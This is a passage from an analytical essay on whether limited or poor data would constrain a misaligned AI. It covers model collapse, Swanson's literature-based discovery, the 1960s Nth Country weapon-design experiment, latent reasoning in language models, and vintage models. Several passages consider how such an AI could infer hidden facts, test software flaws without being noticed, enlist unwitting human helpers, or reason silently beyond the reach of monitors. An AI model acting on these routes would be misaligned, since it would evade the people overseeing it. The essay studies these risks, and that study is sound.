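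Checking a model's output before training on it also helps. *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes experiments in which a model generated solutions to mathematics problems and trained only on those that a separate scoring model approved. Performance rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of new data, but mostly kept rising when the amount grew. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that hidden marks in AI-written text could let developers filter it out. With a reliable outside check, such as the rules of a game, a model can even generate better data than any human could supply.

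Model collapse would therefore restrain a misaligned AI only if it trained its successors on its own unchecked output and had no access to human text. These conditions would be unusual, because copies of human text are widely available.

### Which errors a misaligned AI could correct

Scattered mistakes in public text would give a misaligned AI little trouble. Pretraining averages many of them away, and the system can compare sources for the rest. It can also reason its way to a correction when an error conflicts with something else it knows. For example, anyone who knows Newton's formula for gravity can catch titotal's tenfold error about the attraction between two apples by redoing the sum. Many claims in mathematics, physics and programming can be checked this way, even if every source repeats the same wrong answer.

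Reasoning is much less help when an error is widespread and fits everything else in the record. From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. A system that had read every biology book available in 1950 would have found wide agreement on that number and little reason to doubt it. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan found the correct number, 46, by preparing cells better and recounting. A clever reader might have become less confident after noticing that the evidence came from poor images, but would still have needed new images to get the right count.

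The same applies to many facts about particular places. A company's published security policy may describe checks its staff stopped doing years ago, and every public copy will contain the same error. The system could treat the policy as possibly outdated, but could confirm this only by looking inside the company or testing whether anyone reacts.

Poor data does little to limit an AI system in subjects where many people write independently or where the system can check claims by calculation. It limits the system more where a few sources copy one another and nobody has tested their claims. If a plan depends on such a claim, the system cannot remove the risk that the claim is false by reasoning alone. Polling a thousand copies of itself would not help, because they all learned from the same pages.

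## What public text implies but does not say

Part of the argument's third premise is that the information an AI would need to cause a catastrophe is missing from the data it can get. But information can be missing from every document and still follow from several of them together. Suppose one timetable shows a ferry reaching an island at noon, and another shows the island's last bus leaving at 11:50. Anyone who reads both can work out that the ferry passengers will miss the bus, even though neither timetable says so and the people who wrote them may never have noticed.

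Implicit knowledge consists of conclusions that follow from a body of text although no document in it states them. Some follow with certainty, as a theorem follows from axioms. Many are only probable, such as a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms, and someone has to check them.

People keep secrets out of print, but secrets often leave traces in public text. For example, a company that never discloses which accounting software it uses may still advertise for staff with experience of it. A reader can infer much less about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Someone who combines the information in a hundred books on violin making might discover a fact about varnish that none of the writers knew, but would still be unable to carve a good violin.

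### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known example of implicit knowledge comes from medicine. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off circulation. By the mid-1980s, researchers had reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Diet researchers had reported that fish oil thinned the blood, reduced clumping and helped vessels relax. The two groups did not cite each other. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

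Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". As *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains, his method starts with two sets of articles that have no papers in common. One set connects A (fish oil) with B (thinner blood, for example), and the other connects B with C (Raynaud's). A researcher searches the titles in each set, lists the terms that appear in both, and asks whether these suggest a link between A and C. Swanson later linked magnesium with migraine in the same way.

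*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), a clinical trial, later gave his idea some support. Its 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease. Among these patients, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. They put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 5%, but an exact calculation from these counts gives about 12%.

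The trial's abstract gives fish oil's effects on blood vessels as the reason for the test and doesn't mention Swanson. The result supports his conclusion but doesn't show that his method prompted the research.

Swanson's reasoning also had two weak points that apply to most conclusions of this kind. First, even if fish oil thins the blood and thick blood contributes to Raynaud's, the thinning could be too slight to help patients. Second, having several connections makes a benefit more likely, but less so when the connections are related. If three independent connections each had a 30% chance of producing a benefit, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. Thick blood and clumping platelets are closely related, so the real figure would be lower.

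The other weak point is the number of rival conclusions. A literature that covers 10,000 topics contains almost 50 million pairs of topics, and many of them share some third term. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a computer to list everything the medical literature linked indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more sophisticated statistical measure. Magnesium ranked 166th and 458th on the equivalent lists for migraine.

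The rankings show that a conclusion can follow from public text and still be very hard to pick out. They don't count against Swanson's discovery, because he hadn't worked down a list like this. Someone who tested every candidate in order, with a 17-week trial like the one for fish oil, would have had to run a thousand trials before reaching Swanson's. A system that understood physiology would rank the candidates much better than a program that counts shared terms, but it would still need a trial to confirm its choice.

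A current language model has an advantage over the researchers of the 1980s, because its pretraining data includes both sets of papers. That data also includes accounts of Swanson's work, so asking the model to rediscover the link would not show that it could find the link on its own. Vintage models, trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoid this problem.

### The Nth Country Experiment

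In the 1960s the US government tested how far public text could take people towards a closely guarded secret, the design of a nuclear weapon. American analysts were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what followed.

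The weapon had to be powerful enough to "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations". The physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing support, but had to avoid contact with classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

The laboratory expected the project to take a year. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice described the result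 as a workable design.

The report drew wide attention in 2003 because it suggested that weapon design held essentially no secrets any more, as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). But according to the Nuclear Museum, two of the laboratory's own reviewers found that some of the young physicists' calculations disagreed with the laboratory's detailed calculations, which used software the physicists did not have. Censors have blacked out most of the reviewers' critique, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the disagreement was.

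The censors also removed the report's list of the unclassified sources the physicists used, although Dobson and Selden later told journalists about some of them. Readers of the released version therefore cannot tell how much of the design was already in print and how much the physicists had to infer. The report also has a section on "possible security leaks", both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so some of what the physicists read may have been leaked secrets.

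Dobson and Selden were also not typical readers. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had a great advantage over the scientists of the Second World War because they knew that a bomb could be built. That single bit of information saved them from wondering whether the project was impossible.

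Above all, the experiment produced only a design. According to an appendix, the plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. Frank added that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding was much harder. The physicists believed their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is more powerful, without testing.

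The experiment is good evidence against the third premise when the missing information is a design. An AI that works faster than three physicists could presumably shorten the design stage. But the design was probably never the main obstacle. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and an AI can't obtain that material by reading.

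### What models infer from scattered hints

Swanson and the Livermore physicists had relevant papers in front of them and could think for as long as they liked. A language model may also draw conclusions during training, without anyone asking it to. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, none of which appears in its context window. For example, a model might name who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born, without first writing down the year.

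Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could infer a fact that their training examples only hinted at. They trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". These places were really Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and no example named or described that place.

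A person with a globe could locate a hidden city from its distances to three known places. The first distance puts the city on a circle, the second narrows it to two points, and the third picks out one of them. GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 examples for each hidden city, though Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number that would work. When they asked the model which city a code name stood for, without giving it any distances or letting it reason in writing, it answered correctly 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code name belonged to which would have scored 20%. GPT-3.5 could also combine the answer with things it already knew. When offered a choice between a local dish and dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the local dish a 57% probability on average.

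They set four other tasks.

| Hidden fact | What the training examples showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bias of a coin | Single flips | 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models favoured the right bias, though their direct answers were often wrong |
| An arithmetic rule, such as "add 14" | Single inputs and outputs | GPT-3.5 could state most simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
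| Which two of five rules were in use | Inputs and outputs, with no name for either rule | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Whether each of several variables was 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from many training examples. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, and each example showed only one. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. But Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Their training sets also contained only relevant hints, whereas hints in ordinary pretraining text are scattered among trillions of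 unrelated words.

Later research suggests a simpler explanation for many of these successes. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated several of the experiments with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and found that the extra training often amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept. In a model trained to make cautious choices, the words most closely associated with this push included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

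Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already has the concept and that training merely steers the model toward it. On this account, a model that identifies City 50337 as Paris attaches a new label to its existing concept of Paris, which is much easier than discovering a city that no document mentions. The effect was also fragile. When the researchers trained every layer of the network instead of just one, the model learned the distances and the arithmetic but could hardly name the cities or the rules.

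Familiarity also affects whether models can combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They failed when both facts were new to them, but could succeed when one was new and the other was already familiar. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts stated early in training to explain examples they encounter later.

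Newer models are better at combining familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, he reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. If accuracy kept falling this quickly, a model would have almost no chance of completing a ten-step argument this way.

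But a misaligned AI would rarely have to reason silently. Given a search tool and room to write, it could look up each fact, write it down and combine the notes, which is much closer to what Swanson did. Written reasoning can still fail. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could infer the layout of an invented space from material in the prompt and then use that layout in a new task. The leading reasoning models did much better than most openly available ones, especially when the layout was a simple line, but they still made mistakes.

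The experiments on silent inference are therefore weak evidence of the most a model can work out. They matter more to people who want to control what a model knows, because a model might reconstruct a deleted fact from the remaining documents without any sign of it in its written reasoning.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Treutlein's models were trained only to predict distances, and they learned geography because it improved their predictions. Yudkowsky argues in his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the same pressure applies throughout pretraining. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

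Suppose a web page lists numbers and their prime factors, and one line reads "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer only had to multiply 83 by 97. A model predicting the line from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder. Nobody knows a practical way to factor large enough numbers on an ordinary computer.

Much of what people write is harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing the results section of a paper copy down what their instruments showed, but a model can predict those results only if it knows something about how the experiment would turn out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor who records a patient's symptoms in March and a heart attack in May. The doctor need not have foreseen the heart attack, but a model that could foresee it would predict the notes better. Yudkowsky adds that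 predicting a person's mistakes takes more understanding than making them.

The main objection is that a task can reward an ability without any system ever acquiring it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader pointed out that a perfect predictor of the internet would have to break encryption, because some web pages print worked examples of encryption keys. Nobody expects pretraining to achieve that. The reader saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on existing text, would come near the level at which the argument becomes alarming.

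Another reader objected to Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is a harder task than being human. The reader argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to reject the idea that a model learning to imitate people has no use for abilities people lack, and was not comparing perfect performance at the two tasks.

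Training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes the human level, so the fact that humans wrote the text doesn't impose a ceiling. Measurements of loss don't settle how far a model will actually get. The Chinchilla formula treats a loss of 1.69 as the unpredictable part of text, but a curve fitted to real models cannot distinguish true randomness from patterns that none of those models came close to learning.

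Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't show that a predictor can infer facts for which it has no evidence. If a paper reports a measurement that no other text bears on, even an ideal predictor has to guess the number.

### New results from old records

By late 2026, AI systems were drawing new conclusions from records that experts had already studied. Mark Humphries, a historian of Canada, had been trying since 2022 to identify the artist behind an anonymous sketchbook at Yale University, without success. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes his test of OpenAI's newest model on the same problem. The sketchbook depicts a journey from Montreal to the Great Lakes and back in 1808. Only 34 of its 84 pages have pictures, three of them dated, and the only writing is short captions.

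GPT-6.2 Astra named a probable artist for an 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026). The model found that a Montreal fur trader's diary mentioned a French aristocrat, the Viscount of Chabot, leaving for the interior on 6 June 1808. This fitted a drawing in the sketchbook of waterfalls at what is now Ottawa, dated 8 June. The match made Chabot a good candidate but did not prove he was the artist, because thousands of people travelled the same route in those years.

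The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey, and predicted that the diary would settle the matter. The diary was on microfilm, and Humphries had to request copies from the archive. Its handwriting matched the captions. On 18 June Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch at Fort St. Joseph, and he described the view of the fort that appears in the book. Claude Fable 5.2 was given the same puzzle and also named Chabot after about 35 minutes, but it did not find the diary.

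The diary, the thesis and the sketchbook together implied a name that no document gave, and they also showed where to find the proof. The proof was in an archive rather than in public text, so the model needed a person to fetch it, and Humphries was glad to help. A misaligned AI might find equally willing helpers, since a request for copies of an old diary looks harmless, but each request would leave a record. One solved puzzle doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

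Sometimes the records themselves can be used to check a transcription. Humphries also gave the model an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's old daybook and 353 images of its pages. If a customer bought three yards of cloth at four shillings a yard, the total has to be 12 shillings, so a transcription that shows 17 must contain an error. The model used thousands of sums like this to find and correct misread figures within a few hours.

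Mathematics is the extreme case, because every theorem already follows from axioms that anyone can look up. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof required no new data about the world, and the proof-checking program Lean can verify it, although human experts do not yet understand it.

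How much a misaligned AI could gain from implicit knowledge therefore depends heavily on what it would take to confirm its conclusions. It could often test a suspected flaw in published software on its own copy, without anyone noticing. But if it inferred how a new material would behave, then like Swanson in 1986, it would have a plausible idea and would need someone to run the experiment to find out whether it was true.

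## Models trained only on old texts

Researchers cannot test whether a current language model would have discovered relativity, because its training data already explains it. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a cutoff date, allows this kind of test, because researchers know what people discovered after that date and can check whether the model makes the same discoveries.

### The Einstein test

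Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known experiment with a model trained only on old texts. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he suggested training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would treat this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He thought such a system was still a few years away.

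David Benrimoh and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough only after developers submit their system, then gathers the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough. The testers describe the problem that scientists of the time faced, without hinting at which clues mattered. The system may ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that were feasible at the time. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

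Hassabis's version tests how far a system can get by thinking about a fixed record, which is the subject of the argument's second premise. Letting the system order experiments also tests whether it can work out what evidence it needs, which a misaligned AI short of data would have to do.

### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and computing budget, but trained it on web pages from the FineWeb collection, so that any difference between the two would come from the text.

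The twin did better on average, but the gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930. They suspect that the rest of talkie's shortfall comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Texts from 1930 exist on paper, so software has to read scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues used the same amount of computing power to train models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Models trained on transcriptions from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the text with simple rules raised this to about 70%. Newer AI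 transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which a model trained only on old texts isn't supposed to see. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate noisy text, which suggests that more computing power might recover some of the loss.

Levine and colleagues also asked vintage models to write programs in Python, although the models' training text predates digital computers. The models saw a few randomly chosen Python functions and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with model size. All their correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In one case the prompt contained a function that encoded text by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus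 sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think the decoder suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, but even a model that rarely finds the answer will often pass if it gets 100 attempts. The models also learned from examples that modern people supplied. The results are evidence that a system can learn a little of an entirely new subject from the context window, but not that it could have invented the subject.

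### Smaller vintage models

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project applied the idea to physics with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900. Some of what the model wrote about light agreed with later physics, but this is weak evidence of discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hla taught the model to answer questions using responses written freely by modern language models, which know the later physics.

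GPT-1900 also did poorly on much easier science. Luo and colleagues gave school science questions to several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, and to two modern ones.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
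| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 showed no ability beyond guessing on the harder questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Talkie did somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, but with about eight times as many parameters. Qwen3-4B easily beat Talkie with less than a third of Talkie's parameters.

Some of the gap may come from writing style. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday common sense, kept the questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had an AI model rewrite a sample of them in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. This narrowed the modern model's lead from 30 points to 14.

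### Facts from the future

An answer counts as a discovery only if the training text did not contain it, and modern text is hard to keep out of a collection of old documents. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a modern document, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out anachronistic documents.

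Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, whose training data was meant to end in 1913. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts came from long-running series that the catalogue dated by their first year, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

Luo and colleagues also measured leakage by asking vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Talkie gave correct details for about 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff, but never with the right year. However, it gave both the correct details and the right year for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, so it may have learned more about later events than its answers showed.

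Training a text predictor to hold conversations introduces more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and allowed an example answer to contain only words from an old source document plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this".

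Even these small percentages of leakage could compromise a test of discovery, because a single misdated article on relativity could reveal the answer. A larger model would be more likely to remember such an article.

### Too little old text for a large model

A model large enough for its failures to be informative would need much more text. Levine and colleagues hoped that by the summer of 2026 they could release a vintage model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In September, their website still listed the larger model as planned, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a Polish project using text up to 1918, followed in October with models of at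 most 349 million parameters. In *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, a Polish article on building such models, Wilkowski (2026) blames the shortage of ready-to-use historical text.

A rough calculation shows how far even a trillion tokens would fall short. Talkie had 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Epoch AI's corrected scaling formula recommends. At that ratio, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the whole run would need

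$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

The largest pretraining run that Mohri and colleagues cite used about 1,700 times as much compute as one pass over the old text would, and about 25,000 times as much as talkie's own run. Going over the text five times with a model five times larger would cut the factor of 1,700 to about 70, though the model would learn less from each additional pass.

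A test on relativity is harder still, because it needs an earlier cutoff. Luo and colleagues' collection, which runs from 1700 to 1913, has only 54 billion tokens, of which 70 million come from its one dedicated set of scientific papers, from the Royal Society. The collection is also entirely in English, but much of the physics Einstein read and wrote was in German. If a model trained on it failed to find relativity, gaps in the data would explain the failure as plausibly as poor reasoning would.

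Frontier models are so much larger than vintage models that they do better even on questions about the past. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. But Gemini's training data also covers later events, so it can't provide a clean test of reasoning beyond the record. Failures by existing vintage models are very weak evidence about what a frontier system could do, though success by a small one, with leakage ruled out, would be strong evidence that reasoning can go well beyond the record.

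### What Einstein had that others lacked

History provides better evidence than any model trained only on old texts about whether the discovery of relativity depended on new data. Zahavy argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, that Einstein had very little data to work from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory required. The theory's only known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan.

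In Zahavy's view, a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to improve. It might also have added a planet, because that is a much smaller change than replacing flat space with curved geometry. Einstein instead started by imagining the experience of someone who falls off a roof and feels no gravity, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as locally the same thing.

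Zahavy calls this step abduction, or inventing an explanation for a surprising observation. He contrasts it with induction (generalising from many cases) and deduction (working out what follows from given premises). He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of abduction in science because they have no physical experience. He proposes letting AI systems act inside realistic simulated worlds, where they could run their own thought experiments.

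If Zahavy is right about the history, other physicists were not held back by a lack of data. The same is true of special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Michelson and Morley's result had been public for 18 years when Einstein offered a different explanation.

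Einstein needed far more than three frames of a falling apple, but almost everything he needed was already in print. This is a serious problem for the second premise, that past some point more thinking about the same evidence adds little. Such a point may exist, but generations of capable physicists before Einstein had not reached it.

Zahavy's own account also shows that data mattered more than his thesis suggests. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right geometrical object but dropped it because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's theory for weak gravity. The equations they published instead gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which was one reason Einstein abandoned them in 1915. His new equations gave the right orbit that November. This single well-measured anomaly had done little to suggest the theory, but it helped show which version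 was correct.

His claim about language models is less well supported than his history, because he reports no experiment on whether they can make such a leap. He accepts that a model could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, clashes with the field theory of electromagnetism. Such a contradiction can prompt a search for a new theory even when every prediction is accurate. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, but this doesn't show whether they can make such a leap, because mathematicians had already stated what needed proving.

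Zahavy's history also raises a difficulty for Hassabis's test. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he published it soon afterwards. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could read this crucial idea, so it would only have to finish the work. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether a model could come up with the idea itself would require training text that stops at about 1906.

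### Millions of orbits and the wrong law

A model can also have plenty of data and still not learn the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

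$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of simulated systems, and none was close to Newton's. Three left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law.

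The model didn't need the law to do well at its task. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed a regular path around its sun. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they asked a model trained on the board game Othello to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still gave the right set of legal next moves, which was all its training had rewarded. Better prediction doesn't always require deeper understanding, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text pushes a model towards abilities the text's writers lacked.

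But *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the failure depended on how the model learned. The original model treated each position as a separate symbol, so it started training without any information about which positions were close together. The researchers then built in a few general assumptions, such as smooth space and continuous motion. When the new model was given only a short stretch of each orbit, it had to work out how the planet's motion was changing, and it learned a Newtonian model based on forces. When it was given a long stretch, it could fit the whole ellipse, and it learned Kepler's geometry instead.

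The orbits therefore contained enough information to find the law, but the learner also had to be suited to finding it. These assumptions are simple and contain little information about gravity, but the researchers knew which law they were hoping for, so they could tell when they had succeeded. Someone looking for an unknown law could not check their results against it. Both experiments also used small models trained only on orbits, so they provide little evidence about a system that can read, write equations and test them.

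Training data can still affect how readily a model finds new things. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data. They reason that a model trained on more monofacts should assign more probability to things absent from its training data. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, a standard estimate gives the next sighting a 20% chance of being a new species. In materials science and gene regulation research, raising the share of monofacts consistently led to more discoveries in two families of models.

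Uzunoglu and colleagues' result supports the view that data limits what a model can do, but only for one kind of discovery. Finding another fact of a familiar kind is very different from replacing the theory that explains the known facts, as Einstein did.

Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest running their test forwards, by giving a system everything known today and asking for a breakthrough nobody has made. Frontier models could take this version, since it doesn't require training only on old texts and no existing document contains the answer. The difficulty is checking a new theory about the physical world. Einstein completed the equations of general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not measure the sun's bending of starlight until 1919.

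## Skills that text teaches and skills it only describes

A harmful plan would need skills as well as facts. The argument's third premise is that the data the AI can get either lacks what it would need or is too poor to use. For skills, this is true only in some fields.

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks, public text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone carrying out the task step by step. He compares training a language model on such text to training the chess program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model that learns to predict sentences like "White's attack looks dangerous" gets better at sounding like a commentator, but not necessarily at choosing moves. The small chess models that reached a rating of about 1,500 had learned from the moves themselves.

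Reed gives the board game Dominion as another example. Plenty of strategy advice is available online, but Anthropic's Claude, which writes well about the game, isn't great at playing it. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help where no relevant records exist, because a learner that needs fewer examples still needs some. Reed admits that his claim about what data AI companies have is partly a guess.

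Descriptions are still some help. Someone who has read the rules of chess and some good advice can start practising, and will improve much faster than someone who has to work out the rules. A missing record therefore matters most when the learner also has no easy way to practise and see the results.

### Software and hacking

Reed regards programming as the obvious exception. A program is text, so a public collection of code contains the work itself. Sites such as GitHub also store the history of changes to each program, which shows how people fixed and extended it. An AI can also run its own code to see whether it works.

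Hacking draws on much of the same material. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company at first released it only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this and that the skill was "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the programme that gave those organisations access, also says that a model that can understand and modify complex software can find weaknesses in that software.

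This fits poorly with Reed's broader claim that AIs become good at the things they practise, since Anthropic had not set out to teach the model hacking. But programming and hacking are closely related, so the example is weak evidence about whether practice at coding would help with something as different as running a company. Anthropic's statement also doesn't establish how much the model learned from public writing about computer security. Carlini and colleagues point out that memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model found previously unknown flaws.

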